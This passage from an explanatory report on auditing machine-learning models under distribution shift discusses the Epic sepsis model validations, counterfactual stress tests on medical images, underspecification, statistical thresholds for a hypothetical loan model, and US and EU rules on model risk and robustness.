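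The hospital, the years, the definition and the timing therefore all changed at once. The later Michigan study suggests that timing matters a lot, since the model's AUC there was 0.87, higher than Epic's own figures, when every prediction was included. The two studies covered different patients, so the comparison is rough. Still, the AUC of 0.63 is good evidence that the model gave Michigan's doctors little early warning, though it only weakly supports a change in patients as the reason. Also scoring the same Michigan patients under Epic's definition would have helped to separate the effect of the definition from that of the patients.

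Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' hypothetical scenario lacked the validation, analysis and tuning that a hospital needs to do before deployment. This is a fair reply to criticism of the number of alerts, because a hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer of them. However, changing the threshold can't raise the AUC. Refitting the model could raise it, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this first version as a regression with static coefficients.

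#### What followed

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and can be tuned by each hospital on its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. It told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition didn't exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using data collected just after each system had tuned and installed it. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

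| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The first version's AUC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the new version is an improvement. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were also much closer to what the hospitals found.

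The last column matters for interpreting the others. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

On the third premise, a result from one hospital is a rough guide to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83. The 2021 study therefore gave other hospitals good reason to test the model on their own patients, but little reason to expect an AUC of exactly 0.63. Wong, Currey and colleagues likewise advise each hospital to validate the new version locally. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using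 the original in August 2025.

### Constructed scenarios checked against real ones

A hospital can't validate a model locally until it has patients to test it on, so an auditor may have to construct the scenario. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared constructed scenarios with the real changes they were meant to imitate, but used chest X-rays and mammograms rather than tabular data.

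Researchers trained a generative model on images labelled with the type of scanner and, for the X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. Given an X-ray from one scanner, the model encodes the details particular to that image, then reuses them to redraw it as if it came from another scanner, so that the patient's anatomy stays largely the same. The original diagnosis still serves as the label. The researchers scored classifiers on the redrawn images and compared the change in performance with the change on real images from the other scanner.

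They also tried simple edits, such as more contrast or a slight blur, which resemble the noise tests that banks use for robustness. The correlations below are between the change that each test predicted and the real one:

| Shift | Direction of change correct | Correlation, redrawn images | Correlation, best simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, scanner | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| X-rays, recorded sex | 83% | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
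| X-rays, both | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mammograms, scanner | 96% | 0.69 | lower than 0.69 |

The 83% comes from the shift in recorded sex, where the real changes were smaller and more variable, so their direction was harder to predict. The simple edits did much worse. On the mammograms, they showed minimal degradation, but performance on the real images dropped substantially. A noise test could similarly mislead a bank that used it to predict how a new population would affect its model.

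An auditor with a fixed limit needs to know the size of a drop as well as its direction, and estimates from the redrawn images were less reliable for size. On one mammography scanner, they were considerably too low. The comparison was also easier than real deployment would be, because Stammel and colleagues matched the real X-rays to the originals on diagnosis and age group, which removed any change in the outcome rate. The generative model had also trained on images from the target scanner, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a scanner with no available images.

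The method works partly because redrawing an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. The nearest equivalent for tables is re-creating a fault in the data feed. For changes in a population, there is less evidence from tables, and it includes the single comparison between Hospitals A and B. An auditor should therefore test the third premise on a past change wherever the records allow it.

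### Above the limit, or only above the baseline

The fourth premise requires a limit based on how the model will be used, and a stricter statistical test than the one for whether a drop exists. The loan model's drop of 4.5 points has a margin of 1.9 points, so the drop is real. But the error after the campaign, 17.5%, has a standard error of 1.6 points on 1,000 test rows. This gives a 95% interval of about 14.3% to 20.7%, which includes the lender's limit of 16%. If the true error were exactly 16%, an auditor would still measure 17.5% or more about 18% of the time. Putting the whole interval above the limit would require about 4,500 rows.

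The auditor's advice in the meantime should depend on where the burden of proof lies. If the lender requires evidence that a model is good enough, this model fails because its interval reaches 20.7%. If the auditor has to show that it isn't good enough, an interval that starts at 14.3% is not sufficient evidence. The lender should choose between these rules before anyone sees the results, because afterwards each side will prefer the rule that suits it.

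### Restrict, repair or refuse

Even if all four premises hold, the right remedy still depends largely on the ceiling, the best performance that any model could reach on the scenario with the same features. The loan model is 82.5% accurate after the campaign. If a model trained on plenty of new applicants reaches only 83%, the ceiling is low and refitting will recover almost nothing. If it reaches 88%, refitting could recover about 5.5 percentage points.

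Restricting a model works only if the lender can recognise the affected applicants when they apply. Employment type is on the form, so the lender could send self-employed applicants to human underwriters and keep the model for salaried ones, among whom its error is 10%. After the campaign, though, the underwriters would have to review half of all applications. The lender couldn't do the same with PiML's worst-sample group, because membership depends on outcomes that aren't known when people apply.

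Refusing a model makes sense only if the alternative is better. If the lender's underwriters would misjudge 20% of the new applicants, replacing the model with them would add mistakes. At Michigan in 2021, the alternative was the doctors' own judgement. The sepsis model identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, but it raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 for each such patient. The hospital has to decide whether that is worth the staff's time, and it can't do so from the AUC alone.

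A repaired model needs a resilience test of its own, even if its baseline score is the same as before.

### Equal test scores, different results under stress

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models with about equally good held-out performance. The held-out score can't distinguish between these models, so arbitrary training details, such as the random seed, determine which one the developer gets.

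Suppose the loan table records each applicant's employment type and whether their bank statements show business income, and the two columns agree for everyone in the old data. One model uses employment type and another uses business income. Their predictions are identical on every test row, so no test on the old data could reveal the difference between them. The campaign then brings in 200 salaried applicants who run a small business on the side and default at 15%, like other salaried people. The model that uses employment type predicts their risk correctly, but the other predicts 40%. A lender using the second model with the earlier 20% cut-off rejects all 200 and, at the same profit and loss per loan, forgoes $50,000.

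In the closest real example, D'Amour and colleagues used linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Many variants nearly always occur together, so modellers usually pick one from each cluster. The researchers built 1,000 models that differed only in these picks. All performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance on a group of non-British participants varied much more. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135. A standard rule for picking variants did slightly better than random picks on the British data and no better on the non-British group.

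Models with a higher baseline usually do better on shifted data, but this pattern appears among models whose baselines differ widely. When several candidates have nearly the same baseline, the pattern gives the auditor almost no help in choosing between them.

In a second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used the health records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train 15 neural networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The networks differed only in their random seed and one component. Their baseline scores for finding true cases without false alarms were within about two points of each other. The researchers then imitated a different hospital routine by shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance got worse and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed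 only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions about different patients and times.

Some of the divergence between retrained versions of a model can be due to chance, because scores on small groups are noisy. In a test on photographs of skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the patients' skin types to see how much variation between models would arise at random. Chance could explain the extra variation for one skin type (p = 0.29) but was a less likely explanation for another (p = 0.03). An auditor who compares retrained versions should run a similar shuffling test.

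An auditor can apply a resilience result only to the trained model that was tested. If the developer refits the model with the same code and a new seed, the result may no longer hold. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day had the same baseline performance as one trained with it. When several models perform equally well at baseline, a developer may be able to choose one that lacks a particular weakness.

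### From a small drop to safety

A small drop is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a large drop is that it is unsafe. This is because an auditor needs only one realistic scenario in which the model does badly enough to show that it is unsuitable for a use, but would have to consider every shift that could happen, including those nobody has thought of, to show that it is suitable.

Passing several tests is weaker evidence of resilience than it might seem. D'Amour and colleagues ran a set of stress tests on 100 versions of a language model, trained with different seeds. A version's result on one test usually predicted little about its results on the others, except where two tests probed the same weakness. Tabular models may behave differently, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a loan model that performs well in a new region will also perform well in a recession.

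A small test can also miss a real drop. If the auditor has 5,000 baseline rows but only 200 rows from after the campaign, and the true drop is 4.5 points, the auditor would find no statistically significant drop about 62% of the time. A model that gives every applicant the same risk would also show no drop in skill, because it had none to begin with.

The reverse argument becomes much stronger if the auditor limits the conclusion to a stated set of shifts. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, which a stress test can prove false. For the loan model, the auditor could write that the error stays at or below 16% as long as no more than 40% of applicants are self-employed and the error rate within each employment group stays the same. The lender can check the first condition every week but has to wait for repayment records to check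 the second, so the report should also give a deadline for that check.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, each bank sets its own policy on how large a drop is too large. The current guidance is SR 26-2, set out in full in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which dates from 2011. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative or agentic AI.

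The guidance says that model testing may include out-of-sample testing, which uses held-out rows, and out-of-time testing. It gives no figure for an acceptable drop, but refers to the bank's "established performance thresholds" and suggests that a bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model whose errors persistently fall outside them. It also recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original use, which would include using a lending model on a new kind of applicant.

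The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announces a planned request for information on banks' use of AI.

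A bank validator therefore can't point to an official limit that a model has broken. The best support for the validator's finding is a threshold the bank adopted before the test. If the bank has none, the validator should first recommend setting one.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding but doesn't apply yet. It requires high-risk AI systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

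These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 15 contains no numerical threshold, so much depends on technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness, and delays to the standards were a main reason for the postponement. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. Until then, a lender has to make its own case for what level of robustness is appropriate, and a resilience test on realistic scenarios would be reasonable evidence.

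### Reading the result

| Result | What the auditor may conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop, low ceiling | The scenario is hard for any model with these features. The drop isn't evidence of poor training. | Look for better features. Restrict the model if the alternative for those cases is better. |
| Large drop, high ceiling | A model better suited to the new population would do clearly better. | Find the cause, refit the model and test the new version from the start. |
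| Drop in one group | The model is less reliable for that group, even if the overall error is within the limit. | Confirm the drop on separate rows. Then repair the model or send the group to manual review. |
| Drop within sampling error | The data show neither a drop nor its absence. | Report the whole interval and collect more rows. Until then, plan for the worse end. |
| No drop | The model copes with this scenario, provided the test was large enough and the model beats a constant prediction. | State which shifts the test covered, test the other realistic ones and monitor the model in use. |
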